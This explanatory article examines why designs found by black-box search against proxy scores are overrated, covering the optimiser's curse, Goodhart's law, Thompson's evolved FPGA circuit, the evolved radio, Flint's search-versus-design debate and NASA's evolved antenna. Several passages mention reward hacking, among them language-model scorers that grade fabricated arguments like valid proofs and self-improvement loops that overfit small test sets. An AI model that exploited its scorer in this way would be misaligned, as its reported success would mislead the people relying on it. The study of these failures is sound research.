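# The reliability of designs found by black-box search against proxy objectives

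## What black-box search against a proxy is, and why the winner's score is too high

Black-box search designs things by trial and selection. A program proposes a candidate, such as an antenna shape, a protein sequence, a piece of code or a long list of numbers, and a scorer gives it a number. The program uses only these scores to decide what to keep and what to try next. The search neither needs nor produces an explanation of why one candidate scores higher than another.

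The score is usually a proxy for the designer's intended objective, such as an antenna that works in orbit or a drug that works in a patient, which is impractical to measure thousands of times. The designer instead scores candidates with a simulator, a test suite, a laboratory bench test, or a model trained to predict the impractical measurement. These proxies are useful because they mostly agree with the intended objective on ordinary candidates. But the search returns the highest-scoring candidate of all those it tried, and a score can be high either because the design is good or because the proxy overrates it.

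### The loop and its main algorithms

Every version of the method repeats three steps: propose, score, keep. The versions differ in how far earlier scores shape the next proposals.

In random search, earlier scores do not affect later candidates. The program draws each candidate independently from a fixed distribution and returns the one with the best proxy score. Best-of-n selection is the same procedure, where n is the number of draws.

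A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs. In each generation it gives every member a score, called its "fitness", and picks parents, favouring high scorers. It makes children by copying a parent with random changes (mutation) or by splicing two parents together (crossover), and the children replace weaker members. Some systems now use the same scheme with a language model in place of random mutation. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes one of them, AIRA₂, in which workers built on a language model rewrite machine-learning code. AIRA₂ picks each worker's parent program by its rank in the population, and about 15 per cent of the time it gives the worker two parents instead of one.

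Evolution strategies suit designs described by continuous numbers. In a common form, the program keeps one central design, scores a set of slightly altered copies, and moves the central design towards the copies that scored well.

Bayesian optimisation is used when each score takes a lot of time or money to obtain. The program fits a surrogate model, a learned predictor that is fast to run, to all the scores so far. The surrogate gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untried candidate. The program then measures a candidate with a high predicted score or a wide uncertainty, refits the surrogate, and repeats.

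Practitioners add restarts after a failed run, or keep several populations on separate "islands" and copy good candidates between them. These refinements affect the reliability of the result less than the size of the search does. Selection pressure, meaning how strongly the procedure favours high scores, depends on how many candidates it tries and how few it keeps. Akhbari points out that the relevant count in an evolutionary loop is the total number of candidates scored over all generations, so spreading a budget across more generations does not make the winner's score more reliable.

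### What a designer cannot inspect in advance

The scorer in such a search has faults that nobody knows about. A simulator or test suite accepts far more inputs than anyone can try by hand, and its developers have already fixed the errors they know of, so the first evidence of a remaining error is often a candidate that triggers it. An exploit is a candidate, or a feature of one, that scores well because the scorer is wrong or incomplete.

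Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, writes that nearly everyone who works with evolutionary methods has seen a search exploit a flaw in its scoring rule. In his example, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures in the early 1990s and rewarded them for moving forward. Early attempts produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over or somersaulted in the right direction instead of walking. Lehman calls such outcomes "understandable only in hindsight". The experimenter patches the scoring rule and runs the search again, but the new rule may also have a flaw. Because this happens before the final experiment, it is rarely published, and Lehman suspects that researchers underestimate how common it is. The published record of working evolved designs is therefore a poor guide to how often a first scoring rule works as intended.

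The design may also be unreadable. When an engineer draws a circuit, each part has a stated purpose, so a reviewer who distrusts the simulator can still check the reasoning. A search returns a design and a score but no reasoning, and the design may be a tangle of connections or several million weights. Some evolved designs, such as short programs, are easy to read, and a reviewer can then check the score independently of the scorer by reading the design. When the design is unreadable, the reviewer can check the score only by taking further measurements.

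### The optimiser's curse

A scorer with no systematic bias still gives the winner too high a score on average if its scores contain random error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its usual name. If three options are all worth exactly zero, and each is estimated with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate will therefore get 0.85 less than they expected, on average.

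The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper gives it as 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart (the original printed 0.22) and 0.07 when they are three apart. At a spacing of one, the chosen option is still the best one 73 per cent of the time. So the curse affects the estimated value of the chosen option more than it affects which option is chosen. It is worst when options are nearly equal, and a search that keeps refining its best candidates tends to fill the top ranks with nearly equal options.

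Real candidates vary in merit, so the useful version of the calculation lets the true value vary too. Let V be a candidate's true value, E the scorer's error, and U = V + E the proxy. Suppose that across candidates V and E are independent and normal, each with mean zero. Writing E[…] with brackets for an expected value, the true value to expect from a candidate with score U is

E[V | U] = U · var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

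For jointly normal quantities, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Here the predictor is U = V + E. Since V and E are independent, the covariance of V with U is var(V) and the variance of U is var(V) + var(E), so the slope is var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

If both variances are 1, the slope is one half, so on average half of any score is luck. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54. The proxy has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, so the highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an expected score of 2.18 and an expected true value of 1.09. With 1,000 candidates, the expected score rises to 4.58 and the expected true value to 2.29.

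The overstatement has grown from 1.09 to 2.29, but the longer search was still worth doing because the true value has more than doubled. The score is a bad forecast but still a fine way to rank candidates, because every score shrinks by the same factor and the order doesn't change. The order can change when the scorer measures some candidates more precisely than others. A score of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 0.1 shrinks only to 1.82, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice. Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment of this kind. How well it works depends on how well one knows the variances of the true values and of the error, and the shape of the error distribution.

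Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested whether a real search behaves this way, using one whose candidates were instructions for a language model. Small open-weight Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving arithmetic word problems. Each generation produced four rewrites. The loop scored them on a small set of test items and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction. Another 600 items, which the loop never used for selection, served as a held-out test.

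The cleanest comparison uses only first-generation adoptions, because no earlier choice had used the test items. With 16 items, the gain measured in the loop exceeded the held-out gain by 9.1 points on average. A normal model like the one above, with its spread of true effects taken from a separate pilot, predicted 9.0. With 64 items the observed excess was 3.2 points and the predicted excess 3.8, and with 256 items they were 0.1 and 1.3. Hu and Tang made this comparison after the runs and claim agreement only on average. On the bank queries with 16 items, they observed an excess of 12.9 points, while the model predicted 7.0. Still, the average excess roughly matches the model's predictions, and it shrinks as the number of test items grows.

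By the end of complete runs, which reused the same items for up to 20 generations, the instruction's score was 13 to 20 points above its held-out accuracy with 16 items and 1 to 5 points above with 256. Other algorithms show the same effect. GEPA, an evolutionary optimiser of instructions, started from its own best earlier program and reported improvements of 25 points on two tasks with 16 validation items, but the held-out improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points. MIPROv2, which uses Bayesian optimisation, reported a gain of about 5 points on the bank queries but returned programs 1.6 points worse than the one it started with.

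That last result shows how selection on noise can do harm as well as mislead. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 per cent of the Qwen models' proposals improved on the instruction they would replace. A proposal that is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard deviation of the noise is adopted only if noise lifts its score above the incumbent's. By Hu and Tang's formula, the scores of such proposals that are adopted exceed their true values by 1.53 standard deviations on average. If every proposal were slightly and equally harmful, a loop that drew fresh test items every generation would record a gain with each adoption while real performance gradually fell.

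### When more search stops helping

When errors and true values are both normally distributed, a longer search always yields more true value, though at a falling rate. This result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

In the model with both variances at 1, the probability density of a value v and error e is proportional to exp(−(v² + e²)/2). If a candidate scores 10 with 5 from value and 5 from error, the exponent is −25. If all 10 comes from error, it is −50. The even split is about seventy billion times as likely, so a very high score still means a very good design. This changes if the value stays normal but the error has a heavier tail, so that one error in a thousand exceeds 10 and the chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x³. The value exceeds 10 with a probability below one in 10²³, so almost every candidate that scores 10 is an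 average design with an error of about 10. A score of 20 is even weaker evidence of merit.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the result of strong selection on a proxy score depends on the tails of the value and error distributions. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose that value and error are independent, the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense), and the value's tail is sufficiently lighter. Then, as the score required for selection rises without limit, the expected true value of the selected candidates falls back to the average over all candidates. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the value has no upper bound, the expected true value rises without limit, even if the average error is the same as in the first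 case.

Many engineering objectives have an upper bound: an efficiency, for example, cannot exceed 100 per cent, and a program cannot be more than fully correct. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyse a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an exponentially distributed error. Stricter selection raises the true value at first, but past a certain point only the score keeps rising, because the value is bounded. When the error instead follows a power law with a thicker tail than the value's, higher scores among the top scorers go with lower true values. These are two of the simplest cases of overoptimisation, in which further search raises the proxy while the intended objective stalls or falls.

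A proxy's correlation with the true value does not by itself determine how strictly a designer can select on it. Suppose the correlation, measured over ordinary candidates, is 0.99. If the proxy's error is thick-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to select no more strictly than the top 14 per cent. If the error is normal, their approximation allows selection down to roughly one candidate in fifty billion. A validation study that compares simulator and experiment on a few dozen typical designs measures the correlation but gives almost no information about the tail of the error.

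### The rare exploit

A search does not need a smooth heavy tail to get into this trouble. One rare fault in the scorer will do.

Suppose that one candidate in 100,000 exploits the scorer, and that the search draws candidates independently. The chance of drawing at least one exploit in n draws is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which is 0.0002 for 20 draws and 0.99995 for a million. A designer who checks 20 candidates by hand and finds every score accurate has therefore learned very little about whether a search over a million will find an exploit. Twenty clean checks rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only exploit rates above about one in seven. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 clean checks.

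The effect of an exploit on the result depends on how much it adds to a candidate's score. The table gives the expected figures for the winner in the earlier model, with both variances at 1, when an exploit adds 20 to a candidate's score and nothing to its true value.

| Candidates tried | Winner's score, no exploits | Winner's true value, no exploits | Chance of meeting an exploit | Winner's true value when exploits exist |
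|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.0001 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.99995 | 1.1 |

When some candidates are exploits, the true value of the winner peaks when the search runs to thousands of candidates and then drops. Among a million candidates, around ten are exploits. These outscore everything else, so the search picks the best-scoring of the ten, and the winner's true value is about the same as a search of only ten candidates would give. The fault is hard to detect with the usual statistics, because it lowers the correlation between score and true value only from 0.707 to 0.706.

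An exploit that adds 20 points to a design's score would look odd to anyone who glanced at the scores. One that adds 8 would win the million-candidate search nearly as reliably and could be mistaken for a breakthrough.

All of this assumes random search, in which draws are independent and each has the same small chance of hitting the fault. Genetic algorithms, evolution strategies and Bayesian optimisation use earlier scores to choose later candidates, which can make hitting the fault much more or much less likely.

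If the exploit requires five settings to take particular values, with ten possibilities for each, a random candidate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the combination. If each correct setting raises the score a little on its own, a search that varies one setting at a time and keeps what helps will find all five within 50 trials. If the settings raise the score only in combination, the same search does no better than chance. A population that has settled into one region of the design space may also produce a million close relatives, none of them near the fault. The probability of 0.99995 therefore applies to a million independent draws. For a guided search, the probability depends on whether partial exploits raise the score, which the designer generally does not know beforehand. The outcome after the first success is less uncertain, because the exploiting candidate becomes a parent and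 its descendants inherit the exploit.

Similarity among candidates weakens the ordinary optimiser's curse in one respect, because similar candidates can share measurement error, and an error that all of them share doesn't affect which one wins. In Hu and Tang's loops, the rewrites in a generation resembled each other more than they resembled the instruction they came from, and shared about half of their measurement error. Selecting among them therefore inflates the winner's score less than it would if their errors were independent.

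The tail results above also assume that error and value are independent, and Kwa and colleagues note that this assumption seems to fail in practice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if the error's tail is thickest for the worst designs, stronger selection can drive the expected true value down without limit, even when the error averages zero at every level of quality.

### Goodhart's law and three sources of error

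The general observation predates these models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People usually quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version, that when a measure becomes a target, it "ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's law is too broad to yield specific predictions, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms.

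Their regressional variant is the optimiser's curse: selecting on an inexact score also selects for the score's errors, and no choice of score avoids this. In the extremal variant, the relation between score and goal holds over the observed range but breaks down at the extremes. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can withstand. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of their own environment, calls extremal failures the harder ones to anticipate. The shrinkage formula corrects for random error of known size, but it doesn't help in a region where nobody has compared the score with the truth.

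*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a small example in which the winner's score is too high even without noise. The decision is a single dose between 0 and 1. The fitted model is accurate on the data it was fitted to, but it predicts the best outcome at a dose of 1, where the true outcome is zero. Optimising against the model moves the choice away from the data on which the model was accurate.

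Manheim and Garrabrant's other two variants are causal and adversarial. In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as when a teacher alters grades or a program overwrites its own score. In the adversarial variant, other agents game the measure for their own purposes. This variant matters less here because a genetic algorithm has no purposes, and the failures described so far don't require any.

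Identifying where the error in a design's score comes from is more helpful for judging that particular design. Three sources are common, and each calls for a different check.

Noise means that the same design gets different scores on different occasions, because an instrument fluctuates or the test uses only a sample of cases. Averaging repeated measurements reduces it. In the model with both variances at 1, averaging four independent measurements cuts the error variance to 0.25 and raises the share of a score that one can expect to keep from 0.5 to 0.8.

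A score can also mislead because the test omits conditions the design will meet in use, even if the score is correct for the conditions tested. Lehman warns of simulations that leave out safety-critical situations a robot will face later, and he borrows the example of an office robot that breaks an expensive vase on the way to its destination because the score did not account for the vase. Repeating the test doesn't reveal the omission, because it gives the same score each time. The relevant check is whether the gain transfers when someone measures the design under other conditions.

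The scorer can also be faulty and return the wrong figure even for the conditions it covers. The simulator may have a bug, a learned predictor may be badly off for designs unlike its training examples, or the scoring rule may reward the wrong thing. Lehman's robot, rewarded for each mess it cleans up, does best by making messes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such behaviour in language models, describes scorers that give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same mark. Rerunning a faulty scorer or trying new conditions in it does not help, since the same fault may affect the new scores. Catching the fault takes a different instrument or somebody who can read the design.

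The boundaries are sometimes unclear. If a simulator ignores some physical effect, one could say either that it omits a condition or that its answer is wrong. But the distinction explains why a bad design can pass a held-out test. Running fresh test cases through the same simulator will expose a score that was high because of a lucky sample, but not one that was high because of a bug in the simulator, since the held-out test has the same bug.

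## An evolved circuit whose working could not be explained

Scoring candidates on the real device removes one source of error, which is inaccurate simulation of the physics. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) reported the first experiment of this kind on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose components and wiring a computer can reconfigure. Adrian Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to choose the configuration. The winning circuit did its task perfectly on the bench, but he could not explain how, and its output began to falter when he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

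### The task and the search

The circuit had one input and one output, and had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy for a circuit that can time the input against a clock or a resistor and capacitor, but Thompson supplied neither. The parts of the chip respond in a few nanoseconds, while the waves have periods of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, so the circuit had to measure intervals tens of thousands of times longer than the delays of its parts. Thompson writes that many people thought this was impossible.

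The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, has a grid of 64 × 64 cells. Each cell computes a simple logic function of signals from its four neighbours and passes signals on to them. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner of the grid. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the function and connections of those 100 cells.

The genetic algorithm started with a population of 50 random strings. In each generation it copied the best candidate unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. It applied crossover with a probability of 0.7 and flipped an average of 2.7 bits per child.

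To score a candidate, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. Writing iₜ for the reading after tone t, the score was

fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ · Σ₁ iₜ − k₂ · Σ₁₀ iₜ |

where Σ₁ runs over the five 1 kHz tones, Σ₁₀ runs over the five 10 kHz tones, k₁ is 1/30,730.746 and k₂ is 1/30,527.973. The score grows with the gap between the average output for one tone and the average output for the other. Because of the absolute value, it doesn't matter which tone gives the high output.

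The two constants correct a flaw in the first version of the score. With both set to 1, the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a circuit that just connected its input to its output earned a small score. The search got stuck on these useless circuits, which shows that a scorer made of real instruments can be exploited too. Thompson measured the effect and chose constants, 0.7 per cent apart, that gave such a circuit a score of zero. An earlier rule, which checked only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, had failed because it gave no credit for small improvements.

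The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input, and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was roughly copying its input. By generation 3,500, the output looked right on an oscilloscope, and by about generation 4,100 the last stray spikes had disappeared. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the result. With 50 candidates per generation, the run took about 250,000 measurements of five seconds each and lasted two to three weeks.

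### Cells with no connection to the output

Thompson then tried to find out which of the 100 cells affected the output. He traced every path that could lead to the output, which ruled out about half of them. Next, a program picked cells at random, fixed each one's function output at a constant 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again with a longer test. If the score did not drop, the cell stayed fixed. Some cells in one corner had effects that were individually too small for the program to detect but that added up, so Thompson tested those cells by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

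This left 32 cells. (*The Descent Of The Man-Made*, a popular retelling from Christ's College, Cambridge, gives 37.) Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet holding them at a constant value made the circuit worse. For most of these the harm was slight, an unwanted pulse or a short delay when the tone changed. Holding one cell constant did much more harm, even though no other part of the circuit used the result of its function.

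A wiring diagram shows only the connections meant to carry signals. Cells on a chip can also disturb one another through shared power-supply lines and through the electric and magnetic fields of nearby cells, and Thompson suggested both routes. Ordinary digital design makes such disturbances harmless by giving every component time to settle at 0 or 1 before another component uses the result, so a slightly early or late signal changes nothing. Thompson imposed no such rules, and the evolved circuit is full of feedback loops running in continuous time, where a small change in delay can change the outcome.

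### What the later analysis could and could not explain

Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later analysed the circuit to see how much of it they could explain. They drew it as an ordinary logic diagram and found that it had three parts. While the input is high, logic gates break every feedback loop in the first two parts, which settle into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds. The third part is a loop that holds the output steady. The output changes only after the input falls, and it takes the right value within 200 nanoseconds.

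The circuit responds to how long the input stays high, about 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. But while the input was high, nothing in the circuit seemed to be running. Power consumption dropped to its resting level. The two researchers routed internal signals to an external pin, one at a time, and saw no activity. They also built a small detector on the chip to catch pulses too brief to observe from outside, and it detected none.

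The researchers could explain what happens after the input falls. The first part of the circuit starts to oscillate, and the oscillation begins differently after a long pulse than after a short one. The other two parts turn that difference into a steady high or low output. The delays on the wires between the parts are critical, and all the unconnected cells that influence the circuit lie on or next to those wires. Changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as holding those cells fixed, so the cells influence the circuit by fine-tuning its timing.

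The researchers could not find what stores the length of the pulse. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips could tell the tones apart, so the mechanism depends on some physical property of the FPGA. They ruled out hidden activity and self-heating, and guessed that an unintended capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but could not confirm it.

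Thompson and Layzell could only partly explain the circuit, but they could still conclude that it was very unlikely to drift slowly into some other mode, because it returns to the same logic state every time the input goes high. A five-second test could not have established this, since it cannot show whether a circuit with feedback will change its behaviour after a month of normal running.

### Temperature, and evolving on several chips

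During the run the chip's case stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the fast tone dropped to 0 volts a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C, with the windows open, the output for the slow tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit had no clock, so its only time reference was the behaviour of its own components, whose resistance, capacitance and signal delay vary with temperature.

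Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had performed best in the original region lost about 7 per cent of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score, and the search recovered perfect performance after 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing. The near-perfect score is weaker evidence that the designs transfer reliably, because that circuit was the best of 50 candidates, chosen after measuring them in the new region. The original circuit also performed worse when he tried it on a second, nominally identical chip.

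As a remedy, Thompson proposed to take about ten chips from separate manufacturing batches, hold them at different temperatures, vary the supply voltage, and score each candidate on how well it worked under all of these conditions. A configuration that relied on a peculiarity of one chip would then score badly on the others. Adding noise to a robot simulator or scoring an aerofoil at several flight conditions follows the same reasoning.

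He said the extra chips would require more hardware but no more time, because they could run in parallel. Testing ten chips one after another would stretch a three-week run to thirty weeks. He warned that success was not certain, since no set of chips can cover every combination of conditions. Thompson returned to the problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and, with Layzell, in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000). Around that time, his group had worked out a strategy for evolving robust circuits and said that practically useful circuits of this unconventional kind were in sight. That forecast does not show that the remedy produced a circuit fit for ordinary use.

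A circuit that passes on all ten chips still needs testing on others, because those ten were used to score it. As with clean checks on candidates, a few successes are weak evidence. Passing on ten out of ten randomly chosen new chips would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above 26 per cent.

### The evolved radio

Thompson's circuit did its task under the conditions in which it evolved. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes circuits that got high scores without doing the task at all. Layzell built a board of programmable switches that could wire plug-in components together in any combination. He used a genetic algorithm to try to connect ten transistors, with no capacitors, into an oscillator (a circuit that generates a regular signal) with a target frequency of 25 kHz.

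Ten transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, so a score based only on oscillation could not guide the search at the start. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even when it was just noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But when viewed on an oscilloscope, some high-scoring circuits were producing a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. They had apparently picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. The radio signals earned a good score because they stayed steady enough during the two milliseconds in which the scorer sampled the output.

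These circuits exploited the extra reward for signal strength. Other circuits in Layzell's experiments did oscillate, but they depended on things nobody had thought of as part of the circuit. Some early ones stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was observing them with, which they had used as a path to ground. Some oscillators worked until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench from the mains. Once the computer reloaded them, they worked again with the iron on or off, but they failed if the computer set the switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell think the circuit needed some initial condition, perhaps a stored charge, that only one order produced.

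The successful oscillators were also hard to explain. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones shifted the frequency by as much as 30 per cent, and a simulation that included the expected stray capacitances did not oscillate.

### Flint's argument that search leaves only testing

Salon's news feature *When machines breed* (2004) said that traditional engineers take comfort in rigid specifications, while evolutionary designers have to trust the whole design process. Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) gives a general reason to be wary of that trust. It is about AI systems, but its argument applies to anything that a search produces.

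Flint says that people designing something complicated alternate between building and reorganising. They put parts together, then rearrange them so that each part has a simple, accurate description. Someone can then use a car engine or a database by relying on its description. A person who doubts the description can open the part up and check it against the smaller parts inside, which have their own descriptions. Flint's example is the approval of a new aircraft, for which the regulator requires the manufacturer to describe each subsystem and explain how it works, as well as provide test results.

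A search keeps whatever scores well, and most high-scoring configurations don't divide neatly into parts because the procedure doesn't reward designs that do. The user therefore has no separate parts to check and has to rely on black-box testing, feeding in inputs and looking at the outputs. Flint considers this "only appropriate for simple artifacts".

Flint illustrates the point with a neural network trained to sort lists of whole numbers. The trainer knows exactly what a correct answer is and can generate unlimited examples, and the network passes every test. But the tests always have a longest list and a largest number, and Flint would not stake lives on the network's behaviour beyond them until he had worked out, piece by piece, what it was computing. With an ordinary sorting program, he could find this out by reading the code.

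### Replies to the argument

Readers questioned both halves of the contrast, including the claim that search produces things without parts. One pointed out that living things are highly modular although natural selection made them, and expected trained neural networks to be fairly modular too. Flint agreed, but answered that separable parts are not enough to make something understandable. Biologists have studied trees for centuries and still don't fully understand them, because the parts come without descriptions. Thompson's circuit supports both points. It divided into three parts, but two researchers had to work out what each one did, and they succeeded only partly with the third.

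Another reader doubted that a designed object is automatically easy to understand, arguing that Isaac Newton could not have understood much about a pile of smartphones. Flint replied that he would want Newton to have the documentation too, because people can understand the object when they also have its description.

Others thought that Flint asked too much of testing. One reader said that the sorting example is persuasive because of an artificial condition, that a single wrong answer kills people. This reader would trust the network over a human sorter after several million tests on the inputs it would meet in use, if assured that those inputs wouldn't change, but thought it better not to build a system in which one wrong output is a catastrophe. Flint conceded that the example was extreme, but maintained that some properties of an advanced AI system must hold at every step, and that testing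 from outside can't establish them. For circuits, an assurance about inputs is not enough, because temperature can change while the inputs stay the same, as it did when Thompson's circuit received the same two tones at 23.5 °C and 31.2 °C.

Another reply was that people can be sure of a program they don't understand if it comes with a formal proof of correctness. This works when the requirement is mathematical, as with sorting. A proof about a physical circuit has to start from a model of the hardware. Thompson and Layzell's simulation of their circuit did not do the task, so anyone reasoning from that model would have concluded that the circuit could not work.

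Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether a thing works because of the explanation given for it or because somebody evaluated it and kept it. He said most things work for both reasons, since engineers also test and revise. Flint answered that engineers usually learn from a failed test about a kind of failure they had not anticipated, so they revise the description as well as the object. Christiano also warned that searching for an object and its explanation together would not help much, since the explanation still wouldn't be the reason the object works.

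Flint accepted this last point, which connects with an earlier essay by Christiano on "inaccessible information". Suppose nobody knows Newton's laws and somebody trains a model to predict the positions of the planets. The trainer can check the predictions against observations. If the model must also explain its predictions, the trainer has no true explanation to compare with, and can only reward explanations that are short and sound plausible. The same problem could arise in electronics. The unconfirmed capacitance in Thompson's circuit is a plausible explanation, and a scorer that rewarded plausible explanations would accept it whether or not it was right.

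Flint read Christiano's essay as a strong case against relying on search alone, and said that people designed aeroplanes, railways and most everyday objects by understanding how they work. Christiano agreed that this record gives some hope, but said that design was doing much worse than search in AI. He added that "design" is almost another word for finding some way to do a task. Other readers said that most real systems combine the two, placing components tuned by search within a designed framework.

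### Which tests would have caught the faults

Temperature dependence was the easy fault to catch. Repeating the original scoring test would have missed it, because the laboratory stayed warm. A sweep of input frequencies would also have missed it and might have been falsely reassuring, because at 31.2 °C the output was correct for everything below 1.6 kHz and above 4.5 kHz, which looks like a generous margin around 1 and 10 kHz. Heating and cooling the chip easily revealed the fault. Any electronics engineer would think of doing this, because temperature affects every electronic component. Thompson had a more specific reason, since he knew that the circuit had no clock. Someone who could see only the circuit's input and output would not have known that.

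A tester would have been much less likely to think of the soldering iron. No sensible list of tests includes switching off the tools on the next bench or setting the switches in a different order. A tester who can't list the possible dependencies can still move the circuit to another chip, power supply and building, which changes many conditions at once, including ones nobody has identified. Such a test would probably have exposed the dependence of the radio circuits on their surroundings, as well as that of the circuits that needed the oscilloscope. It would not show which part of the old surroundings mattered, and it would miss a dependence on anything the two places had in common.

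Flint's rule that testing suits simple artefacts therefore needs a qualification. Thompson's circuit was simple by most standards, with 32 working cells, one input and two tones to distinguish. Testing it was difficult because anything physical near it could affect the result, so nobody could list all the conditions to test.

Bird and Layzell contrast engineering, which insulates subsystems from one another to minimise unforeseen side effects, with evolutionary "tinkering", which uses whatever is to hand. Insulation helps even without a description of what each part does. A search restricted to configurations that obey the rules of digital design could still return a circuit nobody can understand, but small changes in delay from cold air or a neighbouring cell would no longer alter its output. However, those rules would have forbidden both the feedback loops and the timing mechanism of Thompson's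 circuit, and without a clock to replace them, the search could not have produced a circuit that told the two tones apart.

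## The evolved antenna flown on NASA's Space Technology 5

On 22 March 2006, NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission, each with an antenna whose shape came from an evolutionary search. The search scored candidate designs in a simulator. Engineers then built and measured the winning designs, which performed much as the simulator had predicted.

### What the mission asked for

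*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) describes the original task. Each satellite was about half a metre across and had two antennas, one on top and one underneath. They were to communicate with a 34-metre ground dish from an orbit reaching about 35,000 km. Each antenna transmitted at 8,470 MHz and received at about 7,209 MHz. It had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm wide and 15.24 cm high.

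ST5's main electrical requirement was an antenna gain of at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40° and 80° from the antenna's axis. Gain is how strongly an antenna radiates in a given direction compared with an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The dBic is a decibel unit of gain for circularly polarised waves, and 0 dBic means the antenna radiates as strongly as the imaginary one.

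The antenna also had to match its cable, because a poor match reflects part of the signal. Engineers measure the mismatch by the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), which is 1 when nothing is reflected. The limits were 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving, equivalent to reflecting about 0.8 and 4 per cent of the power. The problem was hard because the antenna had to meet these limits at two well-separated frequencies while covering such a wide beam.

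### How the search described and scored an antenna

The group decided in advance, based on experience with wire antennas, that the antenna would have four identical arms spaced 90° apart, so the search had to design only one arm. The search used two genetic algorithms, which represented the arm differently.

One algorithm represented each candidate as a small program for drawing a wire in space. The command "forward" added a straight piece of a given length and radius, and three "rotate" commands turned the drawing direction about the x, y or z axis. The commands formed a tree, so an arm could branch. The other algorithm allowed no branches and listed the coordinates of the points where the wire bent, which took 12 numbers for an arm of four segments.

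The scorer was NEC4, a standard program that calculates how wires radiate. For the branching algorithm, the score F was a product of three terms, and the search tried to make it as small as possible:

F = vswr × gain × outlier

The first term multiplies together two adjusted VSWR values, one for each frequency. For receiving, a simulated value v counts as

- 1.1 if v is below 1.1
- v if it lies between 1.1 and 1.25
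- v + 2(v − 1.25) if it is above 1.25.

For transmitting, the upper threshold is 1.15, so the penalty becomes steep before a design reaches the mission's limit. Going below 1.1 does not improve a design's score.

The second term uses the gain g sampled in about 800 directions, every 5° from 40° to 90° off the axis and every 5° around it. It equals 1 + 0.1 · Σ max(0, 0.5 − g). The third term equals 1 plus 0.1 for every sampled direction where the gain is below 0.01 dBic. An antenna that meets every target scores 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. If its gain falls to −1 dBic in one direction, the second term becomes 1.15, the third becomes 1.1, and F rises to 1.53.

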